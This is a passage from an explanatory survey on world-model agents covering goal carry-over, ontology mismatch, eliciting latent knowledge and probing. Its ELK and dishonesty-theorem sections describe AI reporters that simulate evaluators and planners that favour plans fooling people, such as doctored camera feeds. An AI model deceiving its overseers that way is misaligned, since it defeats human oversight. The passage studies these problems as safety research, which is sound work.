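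Wang and colleagues built a factored model that learns which variables influence which others. For each pair, it compares how well it can predict one variable with and without the other, and it keeps the link only if the information gained exceeds a threshold. It then keeps the variables that actions can change and those that influence them, and drops the rest without using any reward. In the example with two doors, it keeps both. On a simulated table with cubes and moving markers, it identified about 90% of the possible links correctly. When the experimenters moved irrelevant objects to positions outside the training range, its predictions stayed accurate, while the accuracy of ordinary models fell by 60 to 90% in some of the more complex settings. With the dynamics frozen, the agent also learned new tasks, such as lifting and stacking a cube, faster than the alternatives did.

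The method's inputs were named variables, such as the position of each cube, so people had already chosen the concepts it started with. Wang and colleagues leave image inputs to future work. The method also discards anything that neither responds to the robot nor influences what the robot controls, even if it matters to people. Their example is a wall clock. An agent that discards the clock can't follow an instruction to open the door only at one o'clock. Similarly, the kitchen robot's code could omit a child standing near the sink, even if the designers later wanted the robot to stop running hot water whenever a child was near. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation because a reward could depend on any variable, so a code that served every possible task could omit nothing.

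Training without any task comes closest to keeping everything, but it takes a lot of resources. Freed and colleagues say that large models trained on unlabelled video for general use avoid tying what they encode to one reward, but need far more data and many more parameters. On six control tasks with distracting videos and camera movements, VIBES scored 701 on average, against 277 for DreamerV3, whose reconstruction loss also encourages it to encode the videos. On two tasks with a robot arm, the two did not differ significantly, but VIBES used 3.3 million parameters and DreamerV3 used 10.5 million.

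Leaving the reward out of training also doesn't remove the expert's habits from the recordings. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both learned to predict Push-T without any reward, but they learned from recordings of an expert that kept heading for the block. To make such a model neutral between tasks, its developers would have to change the recordings as well as the loss.

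## How goals from earlier tasks carry over to later ones

An agent can also keep an old goal after its task changes. Suppose the kitchen robot's designers train it to fetch red cups and then red bowls. It might still go for cups, or it might have learned to fetch anything red. Training on a single task can already give an agent a proxy goal, and training on the next task starts from whatever goal the agent learned from the first.

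### Mazes with one goal or two

Brown and Young (2026) studied such sequences in 298 small agents without a world model. Each agent saw an image of an 8-by-8 maze and learned by trial and error to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal object. Others trained on one and then continued training the same network on a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

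The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. The tests added one colour and two shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced all 276 pairs, one pair per maze, and could go to either object or to neither.

Brown and Young turned these choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the chance that the agent picks A over B is

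P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. "Neither" counts as a third competitor with a score of zero, and an object with a negative score is one that the agent usually leaves alone. To check the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted the rest. They named the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of cases, leaving out near-ties. A single scale therefore describes most of what an agent chooses, although this doesn't show that the network computes anything like a score.

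Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents usually valued shape more than colour, and they valued the cross more than any other shape. They valued black, which was also the colour of the walls, least. Other researchers have found that image networks of this type tend to sort objects by shape, so a different architecture might rank the features differently.

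Agents kept values from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents without distractors. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so it gave the agent no reason to stop going to them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened it and the new feature gained less. An agent trained on another red object and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Order also mattered, as agents often valued the cross much less if they met it in the second stage rather than the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

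### Predicting values from the training history

Their method for predicting these outcomes, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten variables and simulates training on those. In its simplest form there is one variable for each colour and shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its two features. The simulated agent pursues an object on its own with probability

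Π = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training then increases

J = Π + τh(Π)

where h is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to go or not. The second term therefore rewards some indecision, and the number τ sets how much. The slope of J with respect to Π works out to 1 − τv. Training keeps raising the goal's value until v = 1/τ and then stops.

Each feature of the goal receives a share of the increase in proportion to its salience, which is how readily the network learns to value that feature. Each stage starts with the values from the end of the previous one. The full method also models confusion between features, so training on one can raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young chose them to make the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

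A two-stage case is easy to work by hand if we ignore the confusion between features. Let the saliences be 8 for the cross, 4 for red and 4 for the diamond, roughly matching the fitted figures of 8.9, 4.5 and 3.5. Every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal is worth 1.5.

The agent first trains on a red diamond. Red and diamond have equal salience, so each ends at 0.75. When the goal changes to a red cross, the new object is already worth 0.75 because it is red, and it needs only another 0.75. The cross has twice the salience of red, so the cross gains 0.5 and red gains 0.25. The table compares the result with the reverse order and with training on the red cross alone.

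| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The main findings are that the diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red ends up worth twice as much as after training on the red cross alone, and the cross is worth half as much when it comes second. The order of training can also reverse the agent's preference between a blue diamond and a blue cross, where blue is worth nothing. An agent that trained on the red diamond first goes to the diamond 44% of the time and the cross 35%, while one that trained on the red cross first goes to the diamond 31% of the time and the cross 51%.

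Psychologists who study animal conditioning call this mechanism blocking. A rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light added later, because the tone already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the standard 1972 model of blocking.

The hardest test was to fit the 57 numbers using only agents with one stage of training and then predict the choices of agents with two. The error measure, KL divergence, is zero when the predicted chances match the observed ones. The method scored 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely and 0.264 for a version that considered only the last stage. Training history clearly matters, and the update rule captures a good deal of its effect even when fitted only to one-stage agents. A version that pooled the two stages and ignored their order scored 0.202, which suggests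 that order matters much less than which goals the agent trained on. The method also did well when fitted to agents without distractors and tested on agents with them, scoring 0.154 against 0.366 for equal chances.

I would not read these results as a law of how agents form goals, and neither do Brown and Young.

All the agents used the same architecture and training algorithm in the same kind of maze, each with a single random seed, and none had more than two stages. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its parts, an assumption that would fail for a goal such as "a cup, but only if it is clean".

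### Swapped camera views

A goal can also carry over between tasks that an agent learns at the same time. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot policies trained on a large collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. Each policy takes camera images and a written instruction and returns actions. When told to put a spoon on a towel, the policies consistently picked up a coke can instead. The training data included both tasks, but in recordings from different laboratories with different surroundings. The scene apparently influenced the choice of task more than the instruction did.

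Xing and colleagues devised a controlled version of this failure, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used to test a remedy in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. The experimenters trained a simulated robot arm on five tasks shown only from the left and five shown only from the right, then swapped the views. Every task and both ranges of views had appeared in training, but not in these combinations.

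They measured the policy's success rate, which is how often it completed the commanded task, and its shortcut degree, which is how often it instead carried out a task from the group paired with the current view in training. A policy that fails only because the angle is unfamiliar scores low on both. The base policy had a success rate of zero and a shortcut degree of 0.73, so in most of its failures it carried out the wrong task competently.

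The remedy trains two encoders. The first gives similar codes to versions of the same video clip that differ in viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The second gives similar codes to different clips that share such a change. A further loss term discourages overlap between the two codes. The policy then learns to predict the first code for the next few moments and to keep the second out of its description of the present. It chooses actions from the result. With swapped views, its success rate rose to 58% and its shortcut degree fell to 0.05.

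| Policy | Success, original views | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Base policy with altered images in training | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Predicts an ordinary video code | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Full remedy | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |
| Remedy without prediction | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |

Prediction alone barely helped, because an ordinary video code still contains information about the viewpoint. The version without prediction resisted the shortcut as well as the full one, though it did worse on the original views. The code that ignores the view broke the link between view and task, but designers had to decide in advance which changes it should ignore. The remedy also did not improve the robot's understanding of language. In a separate test with altered instructions, its success rate was 2.9%, down from 81.6% with the original ones.

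Xing and colleagues got a similar improvement on a real arm by changing the data. Their policy had learned one object from each of two cameras. With the cameras swapped, it had a shortcut degree of 0.6 and succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, the shortcut degree fell to zero and success rose to 75%. More variety does not always help. When they gave each of ten simulated tasks its own viewpoint, the view identified the task even more precisely, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

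### Where an old goal can survive in a world-model agent

None of these agents plans with a world model. The policy in Kim and colleagues' remedy predicts a future but does not compare the futures that different actions would lead to. The maze agents map images directly to moves, so the old goal and the new one share a single network. A world-model agent has separate parts, and what happens to an old goal depends on which parts the designers replace.

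LeWorldModel has no learned reward or value estimate, so a new goal photograph replaces the old goal entirely, though the code and the dynamics may still reflect the earlier recordings. An old goal can persist more easily in TD-MPC2, which adds a value estimate to the end of each rollout. Suppose the designers of the kitchen robot install a new reward model that gives at most 1 per step for putting cups away, but keep the old value estimate, which gives 5 for a full cup and 0 for a shelved one. With γ = 0.99 and three-step rollouts, shelving a cup scores at most 2.97 while filling it scores 4.85, so the robot keeps filling cups.

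Fine-tuning the reward model instead of replacing it could reproduce the blocking seen in the mazes. Suppose a reward model adds up one weight per feature, with all weights starting at zero, and is trained by gradient descent on squared error. After training on red diamonds worth 1, red and diamond each have a weight of 0.5. If the model is then trained on red crosses worth 1, it already predicts 0.5 from red, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally and cross ends at 0.25. A new reward model trained only on red crosses would give cross a weight of 0.5. This prediction comes from arithmetic, and an experiment on a trained world-model agent would have to confirm it.

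The closest experiment so far tested how agents respond to a changed reward. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained DreamerV2 and PlaNet, two predecessors of DreamerV3, to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. One target gave a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2. They then lowered the better target's reward to 1 and confined the agents to a small area around that target for a while, so the agents gathered new experience only there. An agent that used its model well would have worked out that it should now head for the other target from almost everywhere outside that area, but neither agent did.

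This happened because both agents keep learning from a buffer of past episodes. Most of DreamerV2's buffer dated from before the change, so its reward model kept overestimating the reward for the old target. If a share p of the stored visits to that target have a reward of 4 and the rest have a reward of 1, the estimate that minimizes squared error is 1 + 3p. This is above 2, the reward for the other target, as long as the old visits make up more than a third of the total.

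Emptying the buffer caused the opposite problem. DreamerV2 then learned the correct reward for the old target but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that using separate models for different parts of the environment avoids both problems. A Dreamer agent built this way lowered its estimate for the changed target to about 1 and kept the other at about 2.

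Old data can also make it harder for a world model to learn new dynamics. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walker controlled by DreamerV3. In the later part of the test, the agent averaged a return of 256 when it kept its old experience and 459 when it discarded most of it. After a milder change, discarding old experience hurt performance because much of it was still accurate. The goal stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows only that outdated experience affects performance and doesn't show that an old goal persists.

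Sometimes designers carry the old goal over on purpose. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), a DreamerV3 robot relearns its dynamics after its body or surroundings change, while its encoder and reward predictor stay frozen. This lets it adapt where nobody can supply rewards. But if the reward predictor had learned a proxy goal before the change, the robot would relearn how to pursue that proxy, with no new rewards to correct it.

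## Translating goals and answers between human and learned concepts

The space robot keeps its goal through a change of body because its encoder stays frozen, so its reward predictor still receives inputs encoded as they were during training. Retraining the encoder can change that encoding. Suppose the kitchen robot's latent state is (w, t), for water level and tap opening, and its reward predictor returns the first number. After retraining, the latent state might be (w + t, w − t), which allows equally good predictions. The old reward predictor still returns the first number, so it now rewards an open tap as well as a full cup.

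Anyone who knew how the two codes correspond could recover w by averaging the two new numbers. Usually nobody knows this, and the new code may divide up the world in a way that no formula can undo. Designers face the same problem when they translate a goal into the agent's code and when they translate its answers to their questions back into human concepts.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

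*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent's goal refers to the states of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one. The goal may not be well defined in the new ontology, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum description with no clearly defined atoms, the goal needs a new definition. De Blanc rejects avoiding the crisis by stating goals in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the ontology. His reasons are that people care about the world and that the agent could manipulate the readings.

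His method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state r. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

u_new(s) = Σ u_old(r) φ(r | s), summed over r

To find φ, he also fits a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other. Someone who translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two maps minimise

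Σ [ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sum runs over actions a. T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ are the old and new transition probabilities, A₀ and A₁ are the probabilities of each observation in each state, and D is the KL divergence added up over states. (The printed formula multiplies observation matrices whose dimensions don't match, so the last two terms here follow the paper's text.)

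De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It starts out with a model of four squares and then learns that there are five. A simple search for the best maps gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
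| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so its old values were (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal is still only the right end. The ends translate cleanly because each has its own observation. If the goal had been the second square, with old values (0, 1, 0, 0), the result would have been (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), which counts the new middle square as about half a success. The agent would then prefer a certainty of reaching the middle square to an even chance of reaching the second. The person who set the goal never expressed a view on that choice, because the model they used had no middle square.

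No choice of φ would make the middle square fit. In the new model, a step right from there always leads to the fourth square. Predicting the same step through the old corridor gives the fourth square only a 36% chance, the right end 50%, and staying put 14%. De Blanc's remark that translating back and forth nearly recovers the original information is fair for the old squares, but the middle square is translated back to itself only 28% of the time.

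The search also found several local optima, and the table shows the best of ten runs, so another run might have translated the same goal differently. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large ontologies. The method also needs a list of the states in both ontologies, which a designer can write for a corridor but not for a latent state of 192 numbers.

### When the goal refers to something the new model lacks

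Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a more basic difficulty. People value things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, and they infer nearly all of these instead of observing them directly. They care about the things themselves, not just their own estimates of them. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to really be happy, even if they never find out. But some of the things people value may not exist. A person can want the ghosts in their house to be happy, though no fact about the house determines whether they are.

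An agent that plans with the human's model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that the human's values depend on. Wentworth asks which variables in another model, if any, correspond to a given human concept, and what "correspond" means.

De Blanc's criterion gives an answer for ghosts, and it is instructive. Suppose the old model has two permanent states that look identical, a kitchen with a happy ghost and a kitchen with an unhappy one, while the new model has only one kitchen. Let p be the share of the new kitchen that φ assigns to the happy ghost. For each action, the part of the objective that depends on p is

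−ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½. If a happy ghost is worth 1 and an unhappy one 0, the kitchen is worth ½ whatever the robot does, so the goal stops affecting its choices.

Dropping a goal this way seems sensible if the goal was about ghosts, but the same calculation can also drop a goal that matters. Suppose the two old states are a clean cup and a cup with bacteria that the camera can't see. A model trained on images may merge them, which would make the robot indifferent to hygiene. We can't tell from the structure of the two models whether the new one dropped a distinction because it wasn't real or because the camera couldn't detect it.

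Wentworth thinks that many human concepts have counterparts among learned concepts. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells an observer about others, so a very different mind could recognise the pattern too. His later work on natural latents makes part of this precise, but it helps less with values that depend on hidden facts. In another of his examples, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, and in some of these worlds a massacre is taking place in a distant country. The person ranks those worlds low only if they see news of the massacre in the pictures, so the AI could conclude that the person objects to massacres only when they are in the news.

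Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this problem. They would have to predict each action's consequences themselves, and an action may not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker faced with genetic engineering.

### Learning a goal from people who misjudge what they see

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when designers can recover a goal from ratings like these. They suppose that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight, but rates it by the features they believe it has. If λ is the list of true features, ε the list of believed ones and R the list of weights, then

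value = λ · R, rating = ε · R

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code. The table lists the features the evaluator believes each block has. The ratings are illustrative and follow from weights of −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
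| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. From blocks A to D, a designer can work out the last three weights but learns nothing about the first, which is the weight on vulnerabilities, so a goal that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly. Adding block E, where the evaluator notices the vulnerability, lets the designer work out that this weight is −5.

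This works even though the evaluator still misjudges D, as long as the designer knows about the misjudgement. A designer who used the true features would have two blocks with identical features but different ratings, 3 and −2. In general, the ratings determine the goal if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed the rated examples had.

Designers rarely have a list of the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré prove that features from an AI's internal code can replace them if some fixed linear map turns the AI's features into the human ones. The map must work for both what happens and what the evaluator believes is happening. The ratings then determine the goal under the same condition as before, applied to the AI's features.

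That condition can require many more ratings. If the code has 192 numbers and possible outcomes vary in all 192 directions, designers need at least 192 rated examples, rather than the four needed for the four features of code. The linear map also isn't guaranteed to exist, since a world model can predict perfectly while using a nonlinear re-coding of the variables people use. Someone also has to work out what the AI's code would be if the evaluator's mistaken belief were true. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models for this, but their paper contains no experiments.

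### Two ways to answer a question

Designers would not need to model the evaluator's mistakes if the agent could report them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to do this. Its example is a world-model agent that controls a vault with a diamond inside. The agent's predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the planner chooses the actions whose video looks best to them. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while a fake or a doctored camera feed makes it look safe. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it.

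The designers therefore add a reporter, an extra output network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Let z be the predicted latent state and x̂ the predicted video. Two quite different reporters fit such data:

answer = c(z) or answer = h(x̂)

In the first, c translates the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, c finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. In the second, h predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so they call this reporter the human simulator. Both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. When someone has doctored the feed, the direct translator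 answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". A planner that relies on the human simulator would favour plans that fool people, because those plans get good answers.

Christiano and colleagues then tried to find a training method that reliably produces the direct translator. For each proposed method, they looked for a coherent scenario in which training would produce the human simulator instead.

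| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Let the person operating the vault label the data | Operators know about their own tricks, which observers miss | It simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| Give people AI assistants | Better-informed people can label harder cases | It simulates the assisted people, who may still understand less than the predictor |
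| Penalise complex reporters | Translation needs a few definitions, while simulation needs a whole model of human reasoning | The definitions get longer as the predictor's model grows, but the human model stays the same size |
| Penalise slow reporters | Translation can reuse the predictor's calculations | The training questions may be easy enough for quick human-style reasoning |
| Penalise use of the predictor's last steps | The theft may be settled before the predictor has worked out the video | A thief who doctors the camera first settles what people will see before the theft |
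| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | It checks for the expected predictor and answers nonsense for any other |

The entry on slow reporters is the least conclusive, because Christiano and colleagues say they can't rule out a clever dataset on which translation would be so much faster that training would find it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the ELK report, wants a method that works in the worst case, so a single story of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it, however unlikely the story. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case and adds that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The table therefore gives no estimate of how often an ordinary training run would produce a human simulator.

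### Two theorems about fallible evaluators

Friedl and colleagues proved a mathematical result about the human simulator that applies to agents with or without an explicit world model. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. For example, a football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy will occasionally be honest but not truthful.

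An evaluator, who may be a person or an automated check, gives the agent a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the true value, E the evaluator's guess and s the information the agent has. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some s in training,

the most probable E given s ≠ the most probable Y given s

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the most reward possible on every training distribution. In the kitchen, suppose that cups with foam at the rim are full 30% of the time, but the evaluator marks 90% of them as full. Answering "full" earns 0.9 on average and "not full" earns 0.1, so the optimal agent says "full" even though it thinks the cup is probably not full. Random mistakes don't have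 this effect. An evaluator who gets any cup wrong 20% of the time would mark 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of the foamy cups as full, so the honest answer, "not full", would still earn more reward.

The proof essentially combines this comparison with an earlier result that a sufficiently capable agent has an accurate model of its environment. That result holds for almost all environments in which the answer affects only the reward.

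Removing the evaluator's mistakes from training doesn't guarantee an honest agent. In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the most probable true answer and matching the evaluator. These goals require the same answers in training but different answers in the new distribution, where the evaluator errs. The training environment is therefore ambiguous between them, so by Lemma 1, the general result on goal misgeneralisation, an indifferent method may return an agent with either goal. For example, if every training cup is made of clear glass, "Is it full?" and "Would the evaluator say it is full?" always have the same answer,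 but the answers may differ for an opaque mug.

### How much is impossible?

The theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* support a narrower claim than its title. Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty that an agent is honest based on good behaviour in training alone. Like Lemma 1, it covers only indifferent methods and shows only that they may fail, so it is compatible with a method that produces honest agents 99.9% of the time. Because indifference depends on what the developers know, the theorem would no longer apply if researchers learned that ordinary training strongly tends to produce direct translators, even though the training itself had not changed.

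Theorem 5.1 is closer to an impossibility result, since it shows that every optimal agent is dishonest, without assuming indifference. But designers can avoid its premise by leaving out the questions on which evaluators make predictable mistakes, if they can identify those questions. Real agents also fall short of the optimum. If foamy cups are rare, training may never change an honest agent's answers about them, so the agent could stay honest.

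Like Lemma 1, both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address ontology mismatch, the problem that de Blanc and Wentworth raised. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Their definition of honesty does not cover such questions.

Christiano and colleagues consider this mismatch central to the problem. They discuss having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, so that people could label cases beyond ordinary human understanding. But the best model might have no concept of a diamond or a robber, and then people couldn't use it to label anything except the video. They doubt the mismatch will be as simple as people modeling the world as solid objects while the AI models it as atoms. They are more worried about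 internal calculations that have no short description in any human terms. In 2021 they were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Methods that avoid the premises

The theorems stop applying if the evaluator makes no mistakes in use, so one option is to give evaluators more information. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A world-model agent could similarly extend an imagined rollout so that the robot puts the mug on a scale, letting the evaluator read the predicted weight instead of guessing from the picture. Christiano and colleagues support adding independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might fool them all.

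Training may also favor the right concept over one that reproduces evaluators' errors. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite 2023 experiments in which Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors, even though imitating them all would have fitted the data better. Harris and colleagues suggest that a model can correct feedback when the right concept is already prominent in it, but tends to copy errors that are simple and systematic. This is encouraging for a question about diamonds, but less so for cases where many evaluators are deceived in the same way.

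Their own method adds a description of the evaluator to every training example, to indicate how good the feedback is. When the designers use the model, they ask for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator. This is meant to make even an evaluation simulator useful, since simulating a perfect evaluator would produce true answers.

In one test, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The model was given a label with the value of s. When the trained model was used with the label set to zero, it agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to respond to the label in only six of them.

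This isn't yet evidence that a model can go beyond the evaluators it has seen, because whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than agreeing with it. The training therefore already included evaluators who preferred the truth. Their other test is closer to what the method is meant to do. They trained a model on political articles labelled with one of four partisan viewpoints, then asked for an "unbiased" article, a label that had never appeared in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels only reduced the harm from training on biased data.

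Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on the agent's internal state instead of its answers. Feedback would then no longer be limited to behaviour, but the ambiguity could remain, because a probe trained on the evaluator's labels is a small reporter and it too can learn to predict what the evaluator would say.

Finally, researchers can compare a model's statements with its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test in which a language model states the probability of some fact and then, in a separate conversation, chooses an action that depends on it. If the model acts on the probability it states, then among cases with the same stated probability, it should choose a given action no more often when the fact is true than when it is false. Suppose that for each of 100 mugs, the kitchen robot reports a 50% chance that the mug is full,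 and half of them are. If it stops pouring for 45 of the full mugs and only 5 of the others, its choices depend on information that its reports leave out.

The best current models do fairly well on a related measure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability captures. The share was over 90% for the most capable models and significantly lower for weaker ones. This is good evidence that the most capable models' statements and choices usually agree, but it doesn't show that either is accurate where evaluators are mistaken. If a robot stopped pouring whenever an evaluator would think the mug was full, and reported what the evaluator would think, its words and actions would agree perfectly. The mug test also requires someone to know which mugs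 are full. And like the experiments of Harris and colleagues, both studies used language models, so nobody has yet shown that a reporter attached to a world-model agent's latent state would behave the same way.

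## Testing whether a concept is present and used inside the model

A reporter trained on people's answers can learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true. Designers can avoid part of this problem by taking the labels from an instrument. If they put the kitchen robot's cup on a scale, they have the true water level at every moment and can check whether the latent state contains it. They can then change the level in the latent state to test whether the robot uses it.

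### Reading a concept with a probe

To build a probe for the water level, the designers record the robot filling cups and store each latent state z with the level y from the scale. They freeze the model so that it can't adapt to the test. Then they fit a linear reader, ŷ = w · z + b, and a nonlinear one, usually a small neural network, and score both on recordings that they kept out of the fitting:

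R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average level. A perfect reader scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A reader that does worse than guessing the average has a negative score.

The test recordings should be whole episodes that the probe was not trained on. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on other frames from its training episodes could succeed by memorising the frames it was trained on. For angles, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted separate probes for the sine and the cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

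A high score means little without comparisons. If the same reader does as well on the raw camera image, the encoder has not made the level any easier to read. If it does as well on an untrained network with the same architecture, the score is not due to training. Shuffling the labels shows what score the reader gets when the labels are unrelated to the code. The nonlinear reader needs these controls most, because a powerful enough network can compute the water level itself from any code that preserves the image.

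### The ball and the paddle

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models built for training Atari agents. IRIS compresses each image into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the next symbols. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise from a random image. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, read the true positions from the console's memory, and probed every layer. The table gives the R² on Breakout for each model's best layer.

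| Code and reader | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

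The near-perfect scores for the paddle and the game score are almost no evidence about the models, since probes on raw pixels do just as well. The ball result is better evidence, but the gap between 0.85 and −1.31 exaggerates it. Scores that far below zero mean that the control probes fitted noise in their training frames. In principle, a linear probe could find a bright ball on a dark background by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results. The pixel probe may have failed because it had too few frames to fit its thousands of weights, and a better-fitted one would be a fairer comparison.

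Probing every layer also shows where the information is. Probes of IRIS's image encoder already score 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so its transformer adds only 0.02. In one of DIAMOND's late layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91, so someone using only linear probes would have concluded that this layer no longer represented the ball. The ball was easier to decode in Pong, where linear probes scored 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

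### Readable but not usable

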